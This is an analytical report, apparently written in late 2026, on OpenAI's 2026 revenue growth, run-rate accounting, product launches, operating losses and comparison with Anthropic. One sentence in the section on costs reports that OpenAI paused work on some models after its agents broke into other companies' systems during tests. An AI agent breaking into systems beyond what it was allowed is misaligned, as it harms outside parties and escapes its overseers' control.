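In the same study, the companies that used ChatGPT most heavily tended to have higher revenue and market value per employee in 2025, even after adjustment for industry and size. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the difference, because rich companies can more easily afford it and well-run companies may adopt new software sooner. Chatterji and colleagues state that their data on tasks do not measure effects on productivity. Two of the five worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI and the other three are its employees, so OpenAI could have collected and published later revenue figures.

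A company could get a better answer by giving the tool to a random half of its branches for a year and comparing their costs and sales with the other half's. Choosing the branches at random would make it unlikely that those with the tool were better managed to begin with.

Most other evidence comes from estimates by people who use or buy AI. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), users at business customers reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, somewhat more than BBVA's employees reported. According to 金融界, the US government estimated that 3.5 million federal employees had used ChatGPT during the $1 pilot and saved $1.4 billion, or $400 each. If an hour of an employee's time costs $60, that equals less than seven hours of work, which OpenAI's business users say they save in two weeks or less. The federal figure may be lower because many employees used ChatGPT only occasionally,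 or because the government counted only savings it could find in its budgets.

Neither estimate has a comparison group. The government's decisions from now on should be more informative, because under the pilot an agency had no financial reason to stop using ChatGPT even if it was nearly useless. Agencies now pay each time they use it, so they will have to decide which uses are worth the money.

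## What does the 32% figure measure, and what happened next?

OpenAI's annualized revenue from enterprise customers grew 32% between June and July 2026. Enterprise revenue roughly doubled over the third quarter, but OpenAI's total annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, which left it nearly 20% below plan.

### Revenue or customers?

Bloomberg reported the 32% figure from an internal memo before Friar presented it to shareholders on 14 August. 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report at 3:30 that morning, California time. According to the memo, annualized revenue in July was more than 20% higher than in June, and the enterprise business had grown 32%.

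Accounts of the meeting itself differ. CNBC saw Friar's slides and, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), reported 20% growth in consumer revenue and 32% growth in enterprise customers. Three days after the meeting, 财闻's *ARR或飙至400亿美元，OpenAI营收翻倍，企业业务成为增长核心引擎* (2026) attributed both figures to Brockman and described the 32% as growth in enterprise annualized revenue.

| Account | What grew 20% | What grew 32% |
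|---|---|---|
| 智东西, on the memo | All annualized revenue (more than 20%) | Enterprise business |
| The Next Web, from a person at the meeting | All revenue | Business customers |
| IT之家, on the slides | Consumer revenue | Enterprise customers |
| 财闻, on Brockman's remarks | All annualized revenue (more than 20%) | Enterprise annualized revenue |
| 杨, on the Goldman talk | All annualized revenue | Enterprise business |
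| Hu, on the Goldman talk | All annualized revenue | Enterprise revenue |

The 32% figure almost certainly measures revenue growth. Friar repeated it at a conference in September, and it appears in both press accounts of the talk as growth in the business. 杨 also relied on CNBC, whose August report IT之家 had summarised as growth in customers. "Business customers up 32%" was probably shorthand for revenue from business customers.

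A 32% rise in customers would also have been much faster than OpenAI's earlier growth. Drecksler (2026) reports in *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* that OpenAI's paying business users grew from 5 million in August 2025 to 9 million in February 2026, or about 10% a month. Revenue can grow faster than the number of customers because existing customers can use more tokens.

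The 20% can't be consumer growth if the other accounts are right. If consumer revenue had grown 20% and enterprise revenue 32%, total revenue would have grown between 20% and 32%, or 26% if the two were equal in size. The memo's "more than 20%" is consistent with 26%, but Friar put total growth at 20% in September, and a finance chief is unlikely to round 26% down to 20%.

### How the two growth rates fit together

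Neither Friar nor the memo gave a growth rate for consumer revenue in July, but it follows from the other two once we know how much of June's revenue came from enterprise customers. Call that share *e* and consumer growth *g*. The total is a weighted average of the two parts, so

0.20 = 0.32*e* + *g*(1 − *e*), which gives *g* = (0.20 − 0.32*e*) / (1 − *e*).

Enterprise's share in July is 1.32*e* / 1.20, or 1.1*e*.

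| Enterprise share in June | Consumer growth in July | Enterprise share in July |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.0% | 44.0% |
| 45% | 10.2% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 55.0% |

These results are approximate because the inputs are rounded. If total growth was really 20.5%, for example, consumer growth in the last row would be 9% instead of 8%. But in every row consumer revenue grew quickly by the standards of most companies, which fits Friar's remark that it was growing at a decent pace.

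Friar told shareholders that consumer revenue made up 60% of the total at the start of the year and enterprise revenue 40%. In April OpenAI said enterprise's share was more than 40% and that it expected the two to be equal by the end of 2026. On 14 August Friar said that enterprise had overtaken consumer, and IT之家 quotes her as saying that most of the company's revenue now came from enterprise customers. According to Hu, she said on 8 September that the two had been roughly equal by the middle of the year.

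Enterprise must have made up at least 45.5% of revenue in June to reach half in July. If its share had still been 40% in June, July's growth would have raised it only to 44%, and her August statement would have been wrong. Its share must therefore have risen by several percentage points in the spring, before July's 32% growth.

A second pair of numbers gives almost the same answer. According to 龙 in *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态：Q3 ARR已增35%，2027年或更早上市*, Friar showed slides at a staff meeting on 19 August on which total annualized revenue had grown 35% since the start of the third quarter and enterprise revenue 50%. Those rates would multiply enterprise's share by 1.5/1.35, or about 1.11, so a share of 45% in June would become 50% by mid-August. All her statements are compatible if the June share was between about 45% and 50%. She could fairly call 45% "roughly equal" in September, and enterprise's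 share would have reached 50% at most a few weeks before the shareholder meeting.

金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president confirmed the crossover in early November, saying the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue. The forecast of parity by the end of the year was therefore about five months too late.

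### Why the July rate could not last

Growth of 32% a month for a year multiplies revenue by about 28 (1.32¹² ≈ 28). If OpenAI's enterprise run rate was about $15 billion in June, at that rate it would reach about $420 billion a year later, roughly ten times the whole company's run rate in August. Nobody at OpenAI has predicted this, but readers may annualize the monthly rate because they are more used to annual ones.

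Enterprise growth had already slowed by September. Enterprise revenue grew 32% in July, and three months at that rate would have multiplied it by 2.3, but it only doubled over the quarter. That means it grew about 52% over August and September combined, or an average of about 23% a month, which is still very fast.

OpenAI had also just released new models in July, and customers often try a new model heavily before deciding how much to keep using it. July also has 31 days, while June has 30. If OpenAI multiplies a month's revenue by 12, spending by a customer who uses the same amount every day appears to grow by 3.3%. The extra day wouldn't affect monthly subscriptions, so it explains at most a few points of the 32%.

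One-off projects can have a larger effect. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on tokens in July to convert its COBOL programs to Java. The project adds $12 million to July's run rate, although the bank may spend nothing on it in August. With thousands of customers, the effects of many such projects will cancel out, but the projects are more likely to bunch together just after a new model comes out.

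### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL (*OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). The run rate had passed $25 billion by March, according to reporting by The Information cited in 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*.

The quarterly totals are firmer because they count revenue that OpenAI has already earned. OpenAI told investors that it took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. The 18% increase disappointed some shareholders. On a call on 10 November, OpenAI told investors that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, a figure first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion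 in Third Quarter*. That was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter and almost three times as high as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

According to a Wall Street Journal report in early December, the latest run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

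| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Revenue for the quarter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | $20 billion | | KSL |
| First quarter | | $5.7 billion | 凤凰网科技 |
| March | More than $25 billion | | 赵 |
| Second quarter | | $6.7 billion | 凤凰网科技 |
| Mid-August | More than $40 billion | | PYMNTS |
| Third quarter | | $10 billion | The Straits Times |
| End of September | Almost $50 billion | | KSL |
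| End of November | About $50 billion | | Forlini |

#### Do the run rates and the quarterly totals agree?

OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion for the quarter corresponds to $40 billion a year, but the company gave its run rate for September as almost $50 billion. The run rate is higher because revenue grew during the quarter and was much higher in September than in July.

PYMNTS gave the $40 billion as the run rate in mid-August, though the figure came out together with July's growth rates. Friar said on 19 August that the run rate had grown 35% since the start of the quarter. If it had reached $40 billion by then, it was about $29.6 billion at the end of June, and July's growth of 20% would have taken it to about $35.6 billion.

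These lower numbers fit the quarterly totals better. A run rate that rose steadily from $25 billion at the end of March to $29.6 billion at the end of June would produce about $6.8 billion of revenue, close to the $6.7 billion OpenAI reported. If July's run rate had been $40 billion, June's would have been $33.3 billion, and the second quarter should have brought in about $7.3 billion.

If the run rates were $35.6 billion in July, $42 billion in August and $49 billion in September, and each was one month's revenue times 12, third-quarter revenue was about $10.5 billion. If each rate instead reflected only the last days of the month, revenue was lower earlier in the month and the quarter's total was about $9.7 billion. The reported $10 billion is between these estimates, so the figures are roughly as consistent as rounded numbers from different meetings could be.

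OpenAI has not said which method it uses and declined to explain its calculation to Forlini. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI adds its revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. If that is correct, the subscription part is fairly dependable, since most subscribers will still be there next month. The projected part depends on customers maintaining their recent usage, and it matters more as a larger share of revenue comes from tokens.

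Based on the $29.6 billion total, enterprise's share in June was probably nearer 45% than 50%. In March, consumer revenue would have been $15 billion, or 60% of $25 billion. If enterprise had reached 50% by the end of June, consumer revenue would have fallen slightly, to $14.8 billion. At 45%, it would have risen about 9%, to $16.3 billion. ChatGPT's growth had slowed in the first half of the year, but OpenAI hasn't reported a fall in consumer revenue.

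#### What did Friar mean about July and the second quarter?

The same estimates help settle what Friar meant when she told staff on 29 July that the month's annualized recurring revenue had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. She added that "Q2 was no slouch", according to Quartz. Taken literally, her comparison was between a run rate of about $36 billion and three months' revenue of $6.7 billion.

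赵 takes Friar to mean that OpenAI added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter, and this reading is very probably right. The run rate rose by about $4.6 billion between the end of March and the end of June, from $25 billion to $29.6 billion, and then by about $5.9 billion in July alone. However, the March figure was "more than" $25 billion and may date from before the end of the month.

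The headline on 赵's article can also be read a third way, as saying that July's sales alone beat three months of earlier sales. That would have required more than $6.7 billion in July sales, an annual run rate of over $80 billion, which is inconsistent with every later figure. The article also cites an estimate that the run rate had reached $42 billion by the end of June and was close to $60 billion a month later. OpenAI's own figures were much lower, with the run rate passing $40 billion only around mid-August.

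### How $70 billion became $50 billion

At the end of September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion. Nine days later, the reported figure was $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any customers. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted to compare it directly with Anthropic. The two companies treat sales through cloud providers differently.

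Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model, and the provider keeps a share. Under gross accounting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's share as an expense. Under net accounting, it records only what it receives. The profit is the same either way. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills that the choice depends on how the company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic reports such sales gross, and OpenAI reports at least some of them net.

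OpenAI "grossed up" its revenue to get to $70 billion, adding the money that its usual method leaves out. Investors can reasonably ask for this, and both companies comply with American accounting rules. But the number reached the public without the explanation, so anyone who compared it with August's $40 billion would have calculated growth of 75% in about six weeks, rather than the roughly 25% under OpenAI's usual method.

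The size of the adjustment is harder to explain than the method. According to KSL, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, a $20 billion adjustment would require $125 billion of partner sales, more than the whole grossed-up total. Either OpenAI's partners keep far more than 16%, or the adjustment includes something else.

KSL says OpenAI leaves out all sales through partners such as Amazon and Google, whereas Mills says it records its own share of certain partner sales. Mills is more likely to be right, because companies don't normally leave money they have earned out of their revenue. If OpenAI received 20 cents of each dollar, for example, partner sales of $25 billion would account for the $20 billion gap. OpenAI has not published the split.

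Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies were weaker businesses than their leaders had suggested. That goes too far if the difference came mainly from accounting, as the person who spoke to Reuters said, but the discrepancy was still a fair reason to trust run rates less. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, documents that OpenAI shared with its backers put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of September, so some investors had seen two very different numbers for the same month.

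The accounting method also changes enterprise's share of revenue. If enterprise made up 55% of $50 billion, it was $27.5 billion. Most customers who buy models through a cloud provider are businesses or developers, so if all of the added $20 billion came from them, enterprise would be $47.5 billion out of $70 billion, or 68%. Friar's "crossed" and Brockman's "more than half" therefore probably understate enterprise's share by Anthropic's method.

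The correction changes the growth rates much less than the totals. Mills had reported that the total run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the quarter. On the usual method, it rose from $29.6 billion to $50 billion, or 69%. The two rates are close because the adjustment would have raised the starting and ending figures by about the same proportion.

Enterprise revenue doubled and total revenue grew 69% over the quarter, which means consumer revenue grew roughly 40%. Consumer revenue grew only 8% to 10% in July, so its growth must have sped up in August and September while enterprise growth slowed. Mills's sources similarly said that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

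### The autumn plateau

OpenAI also used a run-rate target to reassure investors after the correction, according to Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*. The target was reportedly $70 billion by the end of 2026, 40% above the company's run rate at the time. It is a future level of revenue, calculated by OpenAI's usual method, though it is easily confused with the September figure.

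The run rate had to grow about 12% a month to get from $50 billion to $70 billion in three months, which must have looked manageable after a quarter of 19% average monthly growth. At that pace, it would have passed $62.6 billion at the end of November, but it was still about $50 billion, or 20% short. That matches the shortfall The Wall Street Journal reported, so the internal plan and the year-end target may well have been the same. Reaching $70 billion would now take 40% growth in December alone, twice July's rate.

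The run rate may still have grown slightly between September and November. "Almost $50 billion" in September could mean $48 billion, and "roughly $50 billion" in November could mean $51 billion, a 6% increase in two months. But growth at July's pace would have taken the run rate to about $70 billion by November, so growth slowed seriously even allowing for rounding. According to Landymore, the Journal's sources said customers had not increased their spending and put much of the blame on the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

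No published figure splits October and November revenue between enterprise and consumer. Enterprise revenue may have kept growing while consumer revenue fell, or both may have stalled. The 32% is therefore the last monthly growth rate available for the enterprise business, and by December it was more than four months old.

Even if the run rate stays at $50 billion through December, OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue should be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because revenue was much lower in July and August. The total for 2026 would be about $35 billion, or 2.7 times the $13.07 billion that Quartz gives for 2025. But quarterly growth would fall from nearly 50% in the third quarter to 25% in the fourth, and then to zero in the first quarter of 2027 if the run rate stayed flat.

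OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion in its published replies. It told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", that advertising was expanding quickly, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. In a statement to the Journal, it also mentioned new commercial opportunities in cybersecurity. The doubling is probably true, since it matches what Mills and Brockman had said earlier, but it covers July to September, while the report was about October and November. If the enterprise business had also grown strongly in those two months, OpenAI would have had good reason to give the newer figure.

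## What produced the growth, and what did it cost?

OpenAI's products for chip design, life sciences and finance probably account for very little of the summer's growth. Quartz reported that at the staff meeting on 29 July, Friar and board chair Bret Taylor credited the growth to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex. The release dates support that explanation. The company was still spending far more than it earned, taking in $10 billion in the third quarter and making an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

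### Two launches on 9 July

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, which includes Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July, the same day as ChatGPT Work. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports Altman's statement that Sol was 54% more token-efficient at coding tasks done by agents. If that means 1.54 times as much work per token, a job needs about 35% fewer tokens and, at an unchanged price per token, costs the customer about 35% less. Customers would then have to give the model 54% more work to keep OpenAI's revenue level. But OpenAI's own cost per job should fall by a similar proportion, so the efficiency gain should hurt its profit margin less than an equivalent price cut would.

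ChatGPT Work combines GPT-5.6 with the technology behind Codex. A manager might ask it to find out why a department overspent last month. It breaks the job into steps, collects figures from the company's applications and files, and produces a spreadsheet or slides, asking for approval before important actions. It can work for hours or repeat a job on a schedule, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

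Longer jobs use up more of the allowance in a customer's plan, and employees who need more can ask an administrator for extra credits. A company that pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees, for example, would have a monthly bill of $30,000. If 100 of those employees each needed $100 of extra credits, the bill would rise by a third, to $40,000, without any new accounts.

Much of July's growth probably came from existing customers in this way, because the launch came three weeks before the end of the month and large companies rarely negotiate a new contract that fast. Existing customers can also cut their spending quickly, which would help explain the flat autumn.

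Two other events may have affected July's revenue. The US administration had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which may have shifted some spending from June to July and made the jump look larger. GPT-5.6 also became the preferred model in Microsoft's office assistant, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). If the assistant was already using an older OpenAI model for the same work, the change would have added little revenue.

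### Could the industry products have done it?

| Period in 2026 | Growth in annualized revenue | General launches and price cuts | Industry launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Enterprise about 10% a month, total about 6% | | GPT-Rosalind preview (16 April), ChatGPT for Excel on every plan (5 May), finance plug-ins for Codex (by June) |
| July | Enterprise 32%, total 20% | GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work (9 July), Luna price cut (30 July) | |
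| August and September | Enterprise about 23% a month, total about 18% | First GPT-6 models (September) | ChatGPT for Financial Services (10 September), end of GPT-Rosalind preview (11 September), GPT-Synopsys announcement (30 September) |
| October and November | Total about zero, enterprise unknown | GPT-6.2 (by mid-November) | Token prices for GPT-Rosalind (5 October) |

The spring growth rates are estimates that assume OpenAI's run rate rose from $25 billion in March to $29.6 billion in June and enterprise's share rose from 40% to 45%. On those assumptions, enterprise revenue was already growing about 10% a month, so the July launches need to account for about 22 of the 32 percentage points.

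GPT-Synopsys can't have contributed to the growth, because OpenAI announced it two months after July ended and was still developing it in November. ChatGPT for Financial Services also came out too late to affect July's sales, and could have added at most three weeks of sales to the third quarter.

GPT-Rosalind was available in time to contribute to the growth, but its sales were too small to explain it. If enterprise's annualised revenue was about $13.3 billion in June, 32% growth added $4.3 billion, or about $355 million in sales for July. To produce the whole increase at the prices OpenAI has charged since October, customers would have had to run nearly 24 million research jobs at $15 each that month, and only approved organisations could use the model.

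The spreadsheet assistant and the finance plug-ins are harder to rule out as causes of the growth, because they work inside ordinary ChatGPT and Codex plans, and any extra use by a bank would appear as ChatGPT or Codex revenue. But both were available before the jump, and in July they would have benefited from GPT-5.6 like everything else OpenAI sells. Banks also use general products such as Codex, so they may well have contributed more to the growth than the products made for them did.

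OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Financial Services and ended the GPT-Rosalind preview in September, just before total revenue stopped growing. Its fastest growth therefore came before it had much to sell specifically to the finance and life sciences industries. The stall doesn't mean the two products failed, since banks and drug companies need time to approve new software.

### How many people use Codex?

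Friar's figure of 25 million Codex users in September is hard to compare with OpenAI's earlier figures. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) gave the number of users in early March. Dresser reported 3 million weekly users in April, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million in June.

After ChatGPT Work came out, OpenAI began counting the two agents together. They had 10 million weekly users by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and more than 40 million by mid-October, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

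| Date in 2026 | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex users | Kahn |
| 8 April | 3 million | Weekly Codex users | Dresser |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Weekly Codex users | OpenAI |
| 9 July | More than 5 million | Weekly Codex users | OpenAI |
| 21 July | 10 million | Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| 8 September | 25 million | "Codex" users, with no period given | Hu |
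| 17 October | More than 40 million | Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work | 机器之心 |

Friar's September figure of 25 million very probably includes ChatGPT Work. The combined total was 10 million in July and 40 million in October. It would have been about 22 million on 8 September if it had grown by a steady percentage, or about 27 million if it had grown by the same number of people each day. Friar's figure falls between these estimates, so it doesn't show that Codex alone had grown eightfold since April.

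Many of these people may pay nothing. The Next Web notes that the July figure counts users rather than paid accounts, and OpenAI's desktop app offers both agents on the free plan. OpenAI merged the Codex app into that desktop app on 9 July, which exposed far more people to Codex.

For revenue, the size of the jobs matters more than the number of users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people used Codex in the first half of the year. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. They also found that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work within OpenAI. If customers make the same switch, some of Codex's growth will come from reduced use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's employees and paid contractors wrote the study, and Friar was one of its reviewers.

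### What is enterprise revenue made of?

OpenAI has not published a split of enterprise revenue between coding, general office use, API access and industry products. The closest substitute is Codex's share of enterprise customers' output tokens, which was 64% in June, but that figure covers only Codex and ChatGPT, not the API. Token share can also differ greatly from revenue share. The same account fee may cover a lawyer's short question or an engineer's hour-long coding job, though the coding job uses far more tokens.

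The API is a large business. Altman said in January that it had added more than $1 billion of annualized revenue in a month, about 5% of OpenAI's total at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*. The API's total revenue can't be worked out from that increase. Demand for new language and image models raised API revenue again in the third quarter, according to 金融界.

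Press accounts of earlier growth also credit general products. For the first quarter, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter* listed Codex, business sales and advertising tests. In August, Webull's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* listed coding software, subscriptions and advertising. In November, OpenAI was still promoting Codex to win business customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

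OpenAI says weekly enterprise users of Codex grew 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering from February to the summer. Engineers could still account for most of the added use if they started from a much larger base. For example, if a company went from 10 lawyers using Codex to 1,080, and from 10,000 engineers to 50,000, it would gain 1,070 lawyers and 40,000 engineers as users.

The same data rank industries by how much they use OpenAI's products, with a category for finance and insurance but none for chip design or drug research. OpenAI could use its billing records to produce a table of revenue by product and industry, which would show how much the industry products earn.

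### What the growth cost

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. The adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay (shares given to employees as part of their compensation), which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界.

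Leaving out share-based pay makes sense when estimating how soon OpenAI will run out of money, because paying in shares uses no cash. But employees would presumably want more cash if they didn't get shares, and each new share reduces existing owners' stakes. Including share-based pay, the operating loss was $9.3 billion in the first quarter and $12.3 billion in the second, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). The third-quarter loss is about $13.5 billion when share-based pay is added back.

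| 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Share-based pay | | About 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss including share-based pay | 9.3 | 12.3 | About 13.5 |
| That loss per dollar of revenue | $1.63 | $1.84 | $1.35 |

The two reported losses differ by the amount of the second quarter's share-based pay. Over the three quarters, OpenAI lost about $35 billion on $22.4 billion of revenue. Quartz reports a net loss of $38.5 billion for all of 2025, but a net loss can include interest and changes in the value of financial agreements, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

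These losses differ from the cash OpenAI spent. If it buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to use it for five years, for example, it spends the cash at once but counts only $6,000 a year as an operating cost. OpenAI has money to cover losses for some time. Friar told staff in August that the company had raised $122 billion in March, according to Dina. That is about 11 times the third quarter's adjusted loss, though spending on data centres could use up the money much faster.

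The adjusted operating margin, which is the loss as a percentage of revenue, improved from −150% to −109%, but the loss itself grew. Adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $1.24 more for every additional dollar of revenue. If that continued, the margin would keep improving towards −24%, but the company would lose more money every quarter.

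Some of the additional spending would have gone on training later models and on hiring, rather than on making the additional sales. The reported quarterly figures don't separate these costs from the cost of the computing used to answer customers' requests, and they don't include a gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers.

### Investment or subsidy?

At an event in San Francisco shortly before 4 December, Friar said the purpose of investing in AI was to create future revenue rather than an immediate return, according to 中财网. GPT-5.6 partly supports this view. OpenAI must have paid for most of the model's training before its public release on 9 July, and all the sales from that release came afterwards. Some of the second quarter's loss was therefore an investment in the third quarter's revenue.

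But a model doesn't stay new for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna 75 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 was out by mid-November. If each model needs a successor within a few months, training is more like a running cost than like building a factory that will be used for decades. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) adds that OpenAI's computing contracts assume it will eventually earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. From $50 billion a year, its revenue would have to grow at least fourfold.

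Critics suspect that OpenAI is buying its growth. Webull asks whether use can grow fast enough to offset falling prices and high computing costs, and Landymore expects investors to ask hard questions unless AI companies start making money. Some evidence supports the critics. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that credits "aggressive price cuts", along with new models and agents, for the recovery in revenue. Taylor told staff that heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had received very high bills and started looking for an alternative. Customers who switched to OpenAI to save money may leave if they find something cheaper.

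OpenAI also pays to serve the people who use ChatGPT for free. In March it had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, according to Webull, so roughly 850 million paid nothing. Advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year by August, or a little over $1 per free user. Friar reasonably sees them as a source of future advertising revenue, but for now they probably cost much more than they bring in.

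But the main price cut came too late to explain July's 32% growth. It may explain more of the growth in August and September, so the criticism applies better to those months.

A gross margin for enterprise customers would do most to settle the argument. Two made-up cases, both consistent with the third quarter's adjusted loss, show how much depends on it:

| Gross margin | Gross profit on $10 billion | Other costs | Loss if revenue doubles and other costs stay the same | Quarterly revenue needed to break even |
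|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 billion | $15.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $31.8 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | $119 billion |

In the first case, Friar's argument works, because selling more would eventually pay for the research. In the second, OpenAI would have to raise prices or make its models much cheaper to run. The margin should include the full cost of the usage included in subscriptions. OpenAI should also report the cost of free users separately, since that cost could make a profitable enterprise business look unprofitable.

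The fourth-quarter results will give an earlier clue. If revenue is about $12.5 billion and adjusted costs stay at $20.9 billion, the loss will fall to $8.4 billion. If costs again rise by $1.24 for each additional dollar of revenue, the loss will grow to about $11.5 billion. A smaller loss would be encouraging, but it could also come from a pause in training, which saves money without making customers more profitable to OpenAI. The company paused work on some new models after its agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, according to CBINEWS.

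It would also help to know whether customers who increased their spending in July were still spending as much in December. If they were, without further discounts, the launches created lasting demand. If most had cut back, OpenAI would need another launch as successful as July's to replace the lost revenue.

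## How does OpenAI's growth compare with its rivals'?

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, grew much faster than OpenAI in 2026 as a whole. OpenAI grew faster in August and September, and its enterprise business probably did in July as well. But by October, Anthropic was growing quickly again while OpenAI's revenue was flat. Google and Microsoft are harder to compare because their cloud revenue combines AI with many other services.

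### When did Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its public share sale on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The 2026 quarterly figures in it are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but they are more reliable than OpenAI's because investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus.

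Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, about a third of OpenAI's. The table uses the quarterly figures from the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

| 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Added since previous quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Added since previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | | $4.7 billion | $2.7 billion (132%) |
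| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $1.0 billion (18%) | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion (144%) |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $3.3 billion (49%) | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion (47%) |

By this measure, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter. In the third, the two grew by almost the same percentage, but Anthropic added $2.1 billion more because it started from a larger total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, First Read* that this was also the first quarter in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and OpenAI's was almost three times.

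Anthropic's run rate overtook OpenAI's a little earlier. It rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If it grew by a steady percentage, it was about $24 billion at the end of March, when OpenAI's was a little over $25 billion, and it passed OpenAI's in early April. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was higher than steady growth would have produced, so its run rate may have passed OpenAI's in March.

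In late May, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's for the first time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion.

### Counting partner sales the same way

The revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI doesn't. One way to correct for this is to count those sales in full for OpenAI too, which raises its run rate for the end of September from almost $50 billion to almost $70 billion.

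The other way is to subtract the partners' share from Anthropic's revenue. According to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, and Reuters estimated that Anthropic paid them about $351 million for this. That was about 16% of the partner sales and just under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. The table assumes that this percentage still held in 2026, and that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would rise by the same 40% as its September run rate.

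| How the companies count partner sales | Anthropic, third-quarter revenue | OpenAI, third-quarter revenue | Anthropic, run rate at end of September | OpenAI, run rate at end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each by its own method | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $71 billion | $50 billion |
| Both in full | $17.0 billion | About $14 billion | $71 billion | $70 billion |
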